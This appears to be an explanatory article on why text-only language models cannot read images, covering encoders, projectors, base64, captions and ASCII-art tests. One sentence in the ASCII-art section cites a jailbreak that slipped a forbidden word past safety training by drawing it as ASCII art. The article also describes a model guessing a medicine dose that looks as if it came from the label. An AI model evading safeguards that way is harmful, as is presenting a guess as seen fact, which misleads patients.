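# Why text-only language models fail on images, and what gaps in vision mean for safe deployment

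## How language models take in text, and how vision is added

A text-only language model takes only text as input and produces text as output. A vision-language model also takes images. Both run behind similar chat windows, so users often cannot tell which one will answer. Suppose someone photographs the label of a medicine bottle, attaches the photo in a chat app that runs on GLM-5.3, and asks how many tablets are safe in a day. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a strong programming model, but Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3* says it "currently supports text-only inputs". The app's developer therefore had to choose whether the app rejects the photo with an error message, passes it to another program that turns it into words, or drops it and sends only the question. If the app drops the photo, GLM-5.3 receives a sensible question without the label it refers to, and still produces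 a reply.

Designers have mostly fitted vision onto machinery that they first built for text, so the account has to begin there.

### From text to numbers

A language model computes with numbers. Before it runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognizes, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Often a token is only part of a word, so "tablets" might become "tablet" and "s". The model's vocabulary is a fixed list of all its tokens, each with its own number, and the model receives the text as a sequence of these numbers.

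The token numbers are arbitrary labels, so token 5,017 is not "more" than token 5,016. The model uses each number to look up a row in its embedding table, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar rows. Hy4 preview, a text-only model from the Chinese company Tencent, has a vocabulary of 120,832 tokens and vectors of 6,144 numbers each, according to Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*. A table of that shape holds about 742 million numbers, and none of its rows represents a pixel.

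The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 78 of them in Hy4 preview. In each layer a step known as attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions. At the end the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In next-token prediction, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. In training, the text already contains the right next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights over trillions of examples to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

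The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to one, so the model always outputs a token. The procedure has no separate signal for a missing input. A model replies "I don't see a photo" only if training has made that sequence of tokens likely, which is one reason models sometimes answer questions about absent images.

Only the embedding table ties the input to text. The layers above it will process any vector of the right length, whether or not it came from the table, and most designs for adding vision make use of this.

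### From pixels to vectors

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each usually made up of three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A model could treat every pixel as a separate position, but attention compares positions in pairs, and that many pixels make about 2.5 billion pairs. A vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors, reduces the number of pairs by cutting the image into small squares called patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the same image becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, which is 196 patches and fewer than 40,000 pairs.

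Suppose the patch in row 5, column 9 of the medicine photo, number 65 in reading order, shows the left half of a printed "8". It begins as 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder multiplies these by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The sum goes through the encoder's own layers, where attention mixes in information from the other 195 patches. The final vector for patch 65 can reflect that its dark curve on white belongs to a digit and that "mg" follows the digit.

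This vector still has the wrong length for the language model that will write the answer, and it represents information differently from that model's own vectors, because the encoder and the language model learned their vectors separately. The projector converts it into a vector the language model can use. The simplest projector computes y = Wv + b, where v is the encoder's vector, W is another learned matrix, b is a learned vector and y is the result. If the encoder's vectors had 1,024 numbers and the language model were as wide as Hy4 preview, W would hold about 6.3 million weights, compared with the language model's 770 billion. Some projectors have two or three layers, and some also merge neighboring patches to shorten the sequence.

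In the last step, the software replaces the placeholder tokens that mark the image's position in the text with the image's vectors, according to Zero To Mastery's *AI & Machine Learning Monthly Newsletter* (October 2025). The language model then receives one sequence containing, in order, vectors for the words before the image, 196 vectors for the patches, and vectors for the question. Lockwood points out in notes on vision-language models that text tokens are whole numbers that index a vocabulary, while visual "tokens" of this kind are vectors from the start and have no vocabulary. The vector for patch 65 need not match any row of the embedding table, and there may be no word for what it encodes.

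The encoder is often small relative to the language model. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model, Kimi-VL, with an encoder of 400 million parameters (learned weights) and a language model of 16 billion. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the same developer, Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, and its encoder has 401 million, according to NVIDIA. The language side grew more than a hundredfold between the two models, while the encoder hardly grew. Nearly all the parameters in such a model are therefore used for language, though parameter counts do not measure how well a system sees.

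### Three ways to connect an image to a language model

Patch 65 followed the most direct method, which places projected vectors among the text tokens and passes them through the same layers. Developers can still treat image and text positions differently. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, for instance, sends each token through only 6 of its 384 specialized subnetworks, or experts. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes a separate adjustment for positions inside an image, to keep vision and text from competing for the same experts.

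Cross-attention keeps the image out of the text sequence. Designers insert extra layers between the existing ones, and in these layers each text position draws on the image's vectors:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The queries Q come from the text, the keys K and values V come from the image encoder's output, and d is the length of each query vector. Each text position receives a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on the patches whose keys best match its query. This does not lengthen the text sequence. If the designers left the original weights unchanged, switching off the extra layers restores the original text-only model.

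The remaining design turns the image into discrete tokens, so that it arrives in the same form as text. An image tokenizer has a codebook, a fixed list of visual units, and replaces each region of the image with the number of a matching unit. In *Learning Vision-Language Alignment in Unified LLMs with 24 Text Tokens per Image*, Irmiger, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this design to Llama 3.2 3B, a text-only model from Meta. They added rows to the embedding table for the image tokens and for a few markers, such as those for the start and end of an image, and left the existing text rows unchanged. They also widened the output layer to match. The model could then predict image tokens as well as words, which let it complete a partial image.

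Irmiger and colleagues call the other two designs "feature-based" because both feed in continuous vectors from an encoder, and they cite earlier findings that such models rely on the text and largely ignore the image. They expect discrete tokens to reduce this tendency, but they do not test this, because their measurements cover only language benchmarks and their evidence on images consists of selected examples. Discrete tokenization also produces many tokens per image. The 13.2 million images in the first part of their training became about 54 billion tokens, or roughly 4,000 per image, partly because their tokenizer has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image.

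### Training

Most developers start with a language model already trained on text. They then usually train only the projector, using captioned images, and keep the encoder and language model frozen. The model still learns by next-token prediction, this time on the captions, and the training program traces the error back through the frozen language model to the projector's weights. A volunteer project, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision NVFP4*, used this method to join the vision encoder of Kimi K2.6 to another company's model, the text-only DeepSeek V4 Flash. The project first had to rebuild the language model at higher numerical precision, because errors can't be traced back to the input through the compressed version that DeepSeek released.

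Most commercial models then go through a longer stage of joint training, in which some or all of the weights can change. Moonshot AI turned its text-only Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 by training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text (Willison 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). Developers keep plain text in the mix because a model that trains only on images loses some of its language skill. The last stage is fine-tuning on questions and answers about images, often together with reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good answers. Irmiger and colleagues used a different order, which discrete tokens make possible. They trained first on images without captions, then on 3.8 million captioned images with an average of 24 text tokens each. Both stages included some plain text.

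Developers also advertise "native" multimodal models, but the term doesn't reliably mean that a model was trained on images from the beginning. Moonshot AI applied it to K2.5, although its predecessor, K2, was "a pure text model" (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

### Which models still take only text

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as "text-only models". The smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. It can therefore run on consumer devices that no company oversees.

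By November 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models accepted images as well as text. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* then ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first and Tencent's Hy4 second, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for third. Of these four, only GLM-5.3 is limited to text. Tencent announced Hy4 on November 4 as the first model in the series with visual understanding; *Introducing Hy4 Preview* (Willison, 2026) recorded that the preview version, released in August, had "no vision". DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash "natively processes images and text". K3.1 Pro belongs to the same family as K3, which has "native vision capabilities" according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3 and is known in Chinese as Zhipu, has since added vision too. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported on November 23 that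 the new model had reached subscribers.

| Developer | Takes only text | Related model that takes images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | OpenAI's closed GPT models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp (August 2026), V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026), GLM-5.4 (November 2026) |
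| Tencent | Hy4 preview (August 2026) | Hy4 (November 2026) |

The change came partly because models now work as agents that build websites and operate software. KrASIA's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* explains that vision lets them inspect and correct their own output. But older models remain available after their successors arrive. Tencent Cloud still lists Hy4 preview beside Hy4 at the same price, and also sells V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The names are similar enough that a customer could easily pick a model without vision by mistake.

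### Three kinds of vision gap

A vision gap is a difference between what a task needs a system to see and what the system can see. Three such gaps can cause a system to fail on the medicine question, and each needs a different fix.

GLM-5.3 has no input for images. Information about the label can reach it only as text written by a person or another program, and pasting in the image file as text does not get around this. Fixing this requires either using a different model or adding a tool that describes images and passes the descriptions to GLM-5.3.

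Other models accept images but see them poorly. Some detail is lost before the encoder starts. DeepSeek's service shrinks large images to about the pixel count of a 1,300 by 1,300 picture, and DeepSeek's *Vision* gives an upper limit of 1,024 tokens per image. At that limit, each token covers about 1,650 pixels, a square about 40 pixels wide. Letters 20 pixels tall in a 5,000 by 5,000 pixel photo shrink to about 5 pixels, which may be too small to read. The experimental model that DeepSeek offered in August had a lower limit of 384 tokens. Weak training also causes losses. umans-ai's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 Vision*, another attempt to add an encoder to a text-only DeepSeek model, comes with a warning that it may be inconsistent on very small text and on where things are in a picture. These weaknesses depend on the task, so a model that easily recognizes a medicine bottle may still misread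 the dose.

A model that accepts images may also never receive the image. An upload can fail, an app can strip the attachment, or the software that runs the model may not support its vision parts. An operator would notice some of these failures at once. For example, when DeepSeek released its experimental vision model, the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, treated the model as text-only and failed on its vision weights, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*.

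In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a model has vision. Z.ai's *Model Overview* lists images and video among the inputs of GLM-5.3-Flash. In August, a user who had downloaded the model complained on Hugging Face, where developers share model weights, that an update had removed image support from its chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model. The user also asked whether Z.ai would release the vision encoder later. This is one person's reading of a change to one file, but if it is right, the same model name referred to a system with vision on Z.ai's own service and one without it on a user's machine.

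## Why an image cannot enter a text-only model

A text-only model accepts only text, so the developer of the medicine app could only reject the photo, drop it or turn it into words.

### The model as a function

Call the model's vocabulary V. The model takes a finite sequence of token numbers from V and returns a probability for every token in V:

f : V* → P(V)

Here V* is the set of all finite sequences of tokens, and P(V) is the set of all probability distributions over V. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) similarly define sequence models over "a finite set of symbols" in *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

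A photo is a grid of color values, which is not in V*. Before the model runs, other software has to refuse the request, remove the photo, or replace it with a sequence that is in V*.

If the software removes the photo, the model's output depends only on the text of the question. Suppose two people ask the same question, one with a photo of a label that allows 2 tablets and the other with a photo of a label that allows 8. The model gives every possible reply the same probability for both people. One of them may still get the right number, by luck or because the drug's usual dose appears in the training data. Further training on text can improve such guesses and make the model more likely to reply "I don't see a photo", but it can't make the reply depend on the label.

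Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the corresponding function for a model with vision:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

The answer is a, the image is x, Z is the image's projected vectors, emb(q) is the question's embeddings, and the brackets join Z and emb(q) into one sequence. Without Z, the image no longer appears on the right-hand side. Only the embedding lookup restricts the input to tokens, so the argument from design applies to the model as developers normally serve it and leaves open whether the model's layers could use an image.

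### A photo pasted as text

One way to get a sequence in V* from an image is to paste in its file as text. Base64 is a standard way to write any file using 64 characters: the letters A–Z and a–z, the digits 0–9, + and /. *Fast Forgiving Base64 Decoding with SIMD Instructions* (2026) explains that each character stands for 6 bits, so four characters carry three bytes. A 300 KB JPEG photo (300,000 bytes) becomes 400,000 characters.

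The number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. English text averages roughly four characters per token, but base64 contains few familiar strings, so it should average fewer. If it averages two, the photo takes 200,000 tokens, a fifth of a million-token context window. An encoder that splits the photo into 196 patches needs about a thousandth as many positions, so attention compares about a millionth as many pairs.

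That comparison favors the encoder, which first shrinks the photo to 224 by 224 pixels. In *Bytes Are All You Need*, Horton, Mehta and colleagues (2023) saved images of that size as JPEGs at the highest quality setting, and the files averaged 48,564 bytes. In base64, at two characters per token, a file that size still takes about 32,000 tokens, or 165 for every patch.

When a JPEG file is pasted as text, the text contains every bit of the file, so an ordinary program can recover the picture exactly. A language model has to work from the characters themselves, and compression leaves very little visible order in them. This lack of order is a bigger problem for the model than the length of the text.

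*Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats* (Pérez, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of JPEG compression. The encoder separates brightness from color and usually stores the color more coarsely. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of fixed patterns, from smooth to finely striped. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, often to zero, and writes runs of repeated values as a value and a count. Finally, it usually applies Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones.

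Because the codes vary in length, a character's position in the text doesn't show which part of the image it encodes. A blank wall takes few bits and a printed label takes many, so the character halfway through the text may encode something near the bottom of the photo. A reader has to decode everything before that character to work out which block it belongs to.

A small change in the picture can also alter most of the text after it. Suppose one pixel of the printed "8" gets darker, and the code for its block grows by one bit. Every later bit moves along by one place, so different characters describe the later blocks even though those blocks look the same. JPEG files normally begin with three bytes that become "/9j/" in base64. If the same bits start one place later, with a zero in front, the result is "f+x/".

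Changing a single byte can make an image file invalid. Pérez and colleagues took small JPEG files and replaced single bytes with every other possible value. When checked with a standard image library, 15% of the altered files were invalid for images of handwritten digits and 18% for small color photos.

The tokenizer then cuts the text in places that have nothing to do with the image. It groups characters that often occur together in ordinary text, so it may treat a "the" that appears by chance in the encoded image as a unit. Huffman codes can start or end in the middle of a byte, base64 characters hold 6 bits each, and tokens hold varying numbers of characters. These boundaries rarely coincide, so the same block of pixels can turn into many different token sequences. A model may well recognize "/9j/" as the start of a JPEG file, since the string is common on the web, but the string is the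 same whether the photo shows a medicine bottle or a beach.

Writing an image as a grid with one number per pixel is simpler and avoids most of these difficulties. *PixelBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small images. GPT-6 Astra chose the right subject from ten options 67.5% of the time. The text-only DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 12.5% of the time, while random guessing would score 10%.

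### Why raw encoder vectors would fail too

Someone who controls the software could bypass the tokens and feed a vision encoder's vectors into the language model's layers. Padding the vectors with zeros would bring them to the right length, but they would still be in a different coordinate system from the language model's.

Training a network does not determine what each coordinate of its vectors represents. If we multiply an encoder's output v by any invertible matrix R and adjust the next layer to undo the multiplication, the combined system behaves exactly as before, although every number in the vector may have changed. So there is no reason to expect the twelfth number in the encoder's vector to mean the same thing as the twelfth number in the language model's. If the encoder's vector were passed directly to the language model, the image would influence the reply, but only in an arbitrary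 way.

Even two language models represent the same words differently. Lee and colleagues took the embedding tables of Moonshot AI's Kimi and of several Qwen3 models, which share 95,369 tokens, and computed the best map of the form Wv + c from one table to the other. The squared error was still 77% to 89% of the squared length of the target vectors. Vectors from an encoder trained on images are therefore unlikely to line up with a language model's embeddings by chance.

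A small amount of training closes much of this gap. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected image encoders to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They froze the encoders and GPT-J and trained only a single linear layer between them on captioned images. GPT-J could then describe images and answer questions about them roughly as well as systems whose developers had also trained the encoder or the language model. With BEIT, an encoder trained on images alone, without labels or captions, GPT-J could still identify broad properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, but it often missed the exact kind of animal. The encoders and GPT-J evidently organize some information in similar ways, but the map between them has to be learned.

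Lee and colleagues did the same at a much larger scale, using language models that included GLM-5.3, the model behind the medicine app. They trained a projector of about 50 million parameters and left GLM-5.3 and the encoder unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images from many academic subjects, the combined system scored 62.9% with the images and 41.9% without them. The score without images is high because many questions can be guessed from their text, so the 21-point difference better measures what the images added.

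The projected vectors differ from word vectors when they enter the model. In the related model GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.02 where the vectors entered the model, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. The frozen layers could therefore work with vectors quite unlike those they were trained on, as long as a trained projector had produced them.

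### Whether the transformer is the obstacle

Nearly all language models are transformers, the design of stacked attention layers that the previous section described. The same design seems able to handle images, since most modern vision encoders are transformers too. A stricter test is whether a transformer can learn from the bytes of an image file, with no program to decode them first.

Horton and colleagues trained ByteFormer to sort photos into 1,000 categories from their file bytes. It was right 77.3% of the time with uncompressed TIFF files, compared with 72.2% for a standard vision transformer of similar size working from decoded pixels. With JPEG files, ByteFormer's accuracy fell to 65.9%, which fits the account of compressed code above. However, ByteFormer isn't a language model. Horton and colleagues had changed the attention mechanism and added steps that shorten the sequence, and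 the JPEG files still took up about 12,140 positions.

Pérez and colleagues used a model closer to a language model. They trained a small Llama-type model to predict the next byte of JPEG files, with one token per byte and a label for the image's category at the end. It identified handwritten digits correctly 97% of the time. It also classified 57% of photos in ten categories correctly, and further training on the labels raised this to over 74%. When they altered one byte in a file, the model's probabilities could be used to locate it exactly in more than 80% of cases. All the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so these results provide little evidence about reading fine print in a photo.

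In *Jpeg-LM*, Han, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2024) used larger images and left the architecture unchanged. They trained the 7-billion-parameter design of Meta's Llama 2 from scratch on 23 million JPEG files of 256 by 256 pixels, each about 5,000 tokens long. Given the first part of a file, the model produced bytes that usually decoded to a plausible completion of the picture, including eyes and small lettering. Han and colleagues note that the bytes "do not have consistent meanings" and depend on their context, but ordinary next-token training was enough to handle this. They tested only image generation, and the model never learned any language, so it could not have answered a question about a label.

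In all three experiments, the network trained on large numbers of image files and received their bytes directly, without base64 or a text tokenizer. The experiments show that a transformer can learn to read compressed images, but nobody has trained GLM-5.3, also a transformer, to do so.

Delétang and colleagues asked what a model can do with image data when its training was mainly on text. They used Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They cut photos into greyscale pieces of 32 by 64 pixels and gave the model each piece as a sequence of 2,048 bytes, one per pixel. The model's task was to predict each byte from the earlier ones. A method called arithmetic coding turns such predictions into a compressed file, in which a byte costs about

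−log₂ p bits

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct value. A blind guess among 256 values costs 8 bits, and a correct value with a probability of one half costs 1 bit.

Chinchilla's predictions compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size (the abstract gives 43.4%), not counting the size of the model. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. Much smaller transformers that Delétang and colleagues had trained only on Wikipedia made the images about twice as large. Delétang and colleagues think it possible, but unlikely, that Chinchilla's training data included some images encoded as text on websites. They think it succeeded by adapting to regularities in the pixels as it processed each sequence.

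This is good evidence that a large text model can use image data that reaches it in a suitable form, but weak evidence that the model recognizes anything in the picture. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar values, and a predictor can exploit this, as PNG does, without identifying any objects. Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of a photo and let it continue the row. The results were less noisy than those from gzip, a general-purpose compressor, but still incoherent.

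The experiment also helps explain why base64 is so much harder. JPEG compression removes most of the regularities that Chinchilla relied on, and what remains looks close to random. On truly random data, Chinchilla's compressed output was 100.8% of the original size, slightly worse than no compression.

Training also makes a difference. *Large Language Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2024) describes a language model with no vision component that was adapted to predict pixels. The model compressed a standard set of photos to 2.83 bits per color value, compared with 2.86 for the best earlier method.

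The medicine app can therefore fail in two ways. If it drops the photo, the model never receives the dose on the label, and no improvement to the model can recover it. If it pastes the photo as base64, the model receives the whole image but hasn't been trained to read it in that form. Raw encoder vectors also fail for lack of training, but only the projector needs to be trained, since GLM-5.3 gained vision without any change to its own weights.

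### What a caption can carry

Most apps that keep a text-only model have another program describe the image and pass the description to the model, rather than sending base64 or adding a new projector. The model reads captions well, but its only information about the image is what the caption includes.

Information theory makes this limit exact. The mutual information I(A; X) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about X. Let X be the image, C the caption, Q the question and A the answer. The language model receives only C and Q, so once these are fixed, the image has no further influence on the answer:

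I(X; A | C, Q) = 0

Now split the information that the caption and answer together carry about the image in two ways:

I(X; C, A | Q) = I(X; C | Q) + I(X; A | C, Q) = I(X; C | Q)

I(X; C, A | Q) = I(X; A | Q) + I(X; C | A, Q) ≥ I(X; A | Q)

Both lines start from the same quantity, so

I(A; X | Q) ≤ I(C; X | Q)

The data-processing inequality implies that an answer drawn from a caption cannot contain more information about the image than the caption does. This limit applies to models of any size that receive only the caption and the question. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the same inequality to derive an upper bound on what any model can get right from a given input.

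*MIRL* (2026) applies the inequality to vision-language models that first describe an image and then reason from their own description. The inequality holds only by analogy for these models, because they can still draw on the image while they reason. It holds strictly for a text-only model, which receives the caption but has no access to the image.

*RAVEN* (2026), a paper on visual memory for navigation, gives the example of a photo of chicken thighs in a refrigerator, which a captioning program may describe as "meat in a refrigerator". Someone later searches for chicken thighs. Suppose the meat was equally likely to be chicken, beef, pork or lamb, and the program would have written the same caption for each. Identifying the meat takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, and the caption supplies none of them, so a model working only from the caption will be right one time in four. If the household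 nearly always buys chicken, a model given this information will be right more often, but it will still have no information from the photo about which meat it shows.

Such omissions are common. *Read Before You Use* (2026) reports that, of 245 cases in which the original material contained the full answer, GPT-4o-mini's captions kept it in only 60.8%.

The limit set by the inequality depends on the caption, so a developer can raise it by getting a better caption. A captioning program that receives the question first can look for the dose and copy it out. An app can also let the language model send follow-up questions to the captioning program, in which case C includes all the replies. But the language model has to ask for the right detail, and a caption often doesn't indicate what it leaves out. If the captioning program describes the medicine photo as "a white bottle of tablets with a printed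 label", GLM-5.3 has no more information about the dose than if the app had dropped the photo. But it can mention the white bottle in its reply, which makes a guessed dose look as if it came from the label.

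## Experiments that give text-only models pictures as text, captions or vectors

A text-only model learns a good deal about medicine bottles from what people write about them, without ever receiving a photo of one. How much it has learned affects both what it can do with a description and how convincing its guesses sound.

### What text teaches about visible things

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) examines whether the relations between color words in a language model match the relations between the colors people see. A complete match is unlikely, according to the paper, because many things besides perception affect how people use color words.

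Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested much more than color in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,400 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Seven of the rating scales were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movement, such as how much people experience "flower" through actions of the hand and arm. At first ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word.

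People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues tested whether the models agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, met this standard in 6 of their 14 sets of ratings on the general scales, but in none of their 12 sets for the senses or their 10 for movement.

The size of the shortfall differed between the senses. Xu and colleagues measured it as

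d = (agreement between people − agreement between model and people) / standard deviation

For sight, d was 1.44 for GPT-3.5 and 2.10 for PaLM, compared with 2.79 and 5.46 for taste. PaLM came closest to people on sight, so text seems to contain more information about how things look than about how they taste, though not enough to match a person's ratings.

GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. GPT-4 met the human standard for sight, while Gemini did only slightly better than PaLM. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that people associate most closely with sight, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the images helped. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, which OpenAI has not fully disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. A stronger text-only model may therefore be able to close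 much of the gap without images.

All these ratings concern what a word usually brings to mind. GLM-5.3 could use the same kind of knowledge to answer that pill bottles are often white or orange, but not to determine what is printed on a particular label.

Another way to measure what text teaches is to add vision to text-trained models and compare how well they use it. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than a hundred language models from scratch, so they knew what text each had learned from. Most had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. They then connected each model to a vision encoder, trained it on captioned images and on questions about images, and scored it on 16 benchmarks.

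Text about reasoning, such as code, mathematics and science, helped more than descriptions of the visible world. Scores kept rising until reasoning text made up about three quarters of the training data. A little text about objects, colors and positions was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Reasoning text helped with three vision encoders, mainly on tasks such as counting, spatial puzzles and science diagrams. Recognizing things and reading print depended more on the choice of encoder and on the later training with images.

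These effects are small. Across 24 mixtures of reasoning text and visual text, the average score ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and the team used a single random seed throughout. Han, Tong and colleagues also suggest that reasoning learned from text transfers directly to pictures, but their evidence is thin. When they raised the share of code reasoning in the training text from 0% to 100%, the models' explanations of visual puzzles became about six times longer, but the share that a second language model judged logically sound rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%.

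The most relevant scores for the medicine app are those for reading printed text and charts. Even the two models trained on the most text, a trillion tokens each, scored only 21% and 24% on these tasks after image training. Training on text prepares a model to reason about what an image encoder detects, but it does little to help the model read a blurred "8".

### Pictures written as characters, code or numbers

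A text-only model can receive a picture directly if someone draws it in text. ASCII art does this by arranging keyboard characters into shapes, such as slashes that form a roof or parentheses that form a face. Unlike the base64 text of a JPEG, ASCII art keeps the shapes visible to a human reader.

For *ASCIIEval*, Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024) collected 3,526 ASCII drawings of 359 things by human artists and removed any words that gave the answer away. The model reads the drawing as text and picks its subject from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Three people who each tried 100 drawings averaged 98.33%.

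DeepSeek-V3 scored highest among the open text-only models, at 35.94%. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 32.31%, and several smaller models scored close to 25%. GPT-5, a vision-language model, scored 55.90% when Jia and colleagues gave it the drawings as text and 87.81% when they gave it the same drawings as images.

Among the open models, those trained on images scored slightly lower on the text drawings than text-only models of the same size and series. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 27.57%, and its vision-language counterpart scored 25.05%. At 32 billion parameters, the scores were 31.65% and 29.82%. GPT-5's lead may therefore come from its being a stronger model rather than from its training on images.

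Text turns a drawing into a single sequence of characters. If every line has w characters and a line break, the character directly below another comes w + 1 characters later. Real drawings have lines of different lengths, and the tokenizer groups their characters into runs of different lengths, so the number of tokens between a character and the one below it changes from line to line. Jia and colleagues suspect that this is the main obstacle. In one of their examples, a tokenizer cuts a small dog into 13 pieces that mostly don't follow its outline.

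Models given the drawings as text did better on small ones, where a few neighboring characters can be enough to suggest a dog's face, but models given them as images did better on large ones, which look more like ordinary pictures. The text models may therefore have recognized familiar strings more than shapes.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model, on drawings and their correct answers, and its score fell from 28.28% to 26.23%. They then had GPT-5 explain which characters form which part of each drawing, and trained the small model on 6,309 of these explanations. Its score rose to 35.66%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's. They believe the model had learned to combine memorized fragments and was no better at perceiving two-dimensional shapes.

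Attackers can use even this weak ability, so text-only models are not completely immune to visual tricks. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which a request got past the model's safety training by spelling out a forbidden word as ASCII art.

Drawing code is a more convenient format for a language model. SVG, a common language for web graphics, might describe a traffic light as a tall dark rectangle and three circles, each with a position, a radius and a color. The model can work out from the coordinates that the red circle is on top, without having to piece the circle together from scattered characters. Zhang and colleagues note that such code represents an image's appearance only indirectly, because a separate program expands each shape into many pixels. In their own test, which used grids of pixel values, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored little better than chance.

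*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024) introduced SGP-Bench, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a picture by reading only the code that would produce it. The programs include SVG drawings and designs for two- and three-dimensional objects. The test also repeats the questions after shifting or rotating the drawings. Shifting a drawing changes coordinates throughout the code but not what the drawing shows, so a model that relies on having seen the exact code before should give inconsistent answers.

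Jia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between models' scores on SGP-Bench and on the team's test of ASCII drawings. They see this as a sign that both tests measure skill at finding visual information in text. General ability could produce the same correlation, since strong models tend to do well on most tests.

Language models can also draw by writing code. Han, Tong and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision networks trained on scenes drawn this way later worked on real photos. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that open models still struggled to produce usable graphics code from a description, although reinforcement learning improved the results. Both findings can hold, because many rough drawings may be useful for training even when few of them would satisfy a person who had asked for one.

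None of these formats would help someone with a photo of a medicine bottle. A program could trace the photo into SVG or reduce it to characters, but it would have to preserve the small print, and it would be simpler to read the print and pass the words to the model.

### Frozen language models with a small trained part

The experiments by Merullo and by Lee, described above, gave frozen language models vision by training only a projector, which feeds the model unfamiliar vectors. In *Beyond Text*, Zhu, Wei and Lu avoided those vectors with the V2L tokenizer, which translates an image into items from the language model's own vocabulary. An unmodified LLaMA 2 can then read the result as ordinary tokens.

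The translation relies on CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. Single tokens are often fragments with little meaning, so Zhu and colleagues first joined LLaMA 2's tokens into pairs and triples. They used CLIP to compare these combinations with a large set of photos and kept the five best matches for each photo, which gave a list of 11,908 items. For a new image, the system picks the 5 or 21 items whose vectors are closest to the image's. The four closest items for one photo were "flavoredcoffee", "espressos", "nespressos" and "lungo".

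LLaMA 2 then received a prompt with a few examples, each pairing a list of items with its correct category, followed by the list for a new photo. The 70-billion-parameter version chose the right category 97.8% of the time with two possible categories and five examples of each, and 95.6% with five categories. Frozen, a 2021 system that also left its language model unchanged, scored 66.0% and 33.8% in the same comparison.

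CLIP accounts for most of this result. The smallest LLaMA 2, with a tenth as many parameters, scored 95.3% and 94.0%, so a larger language model added little. CLIP recognized the coffee before LLaMA 2 read the words "espressos" and "lungo".

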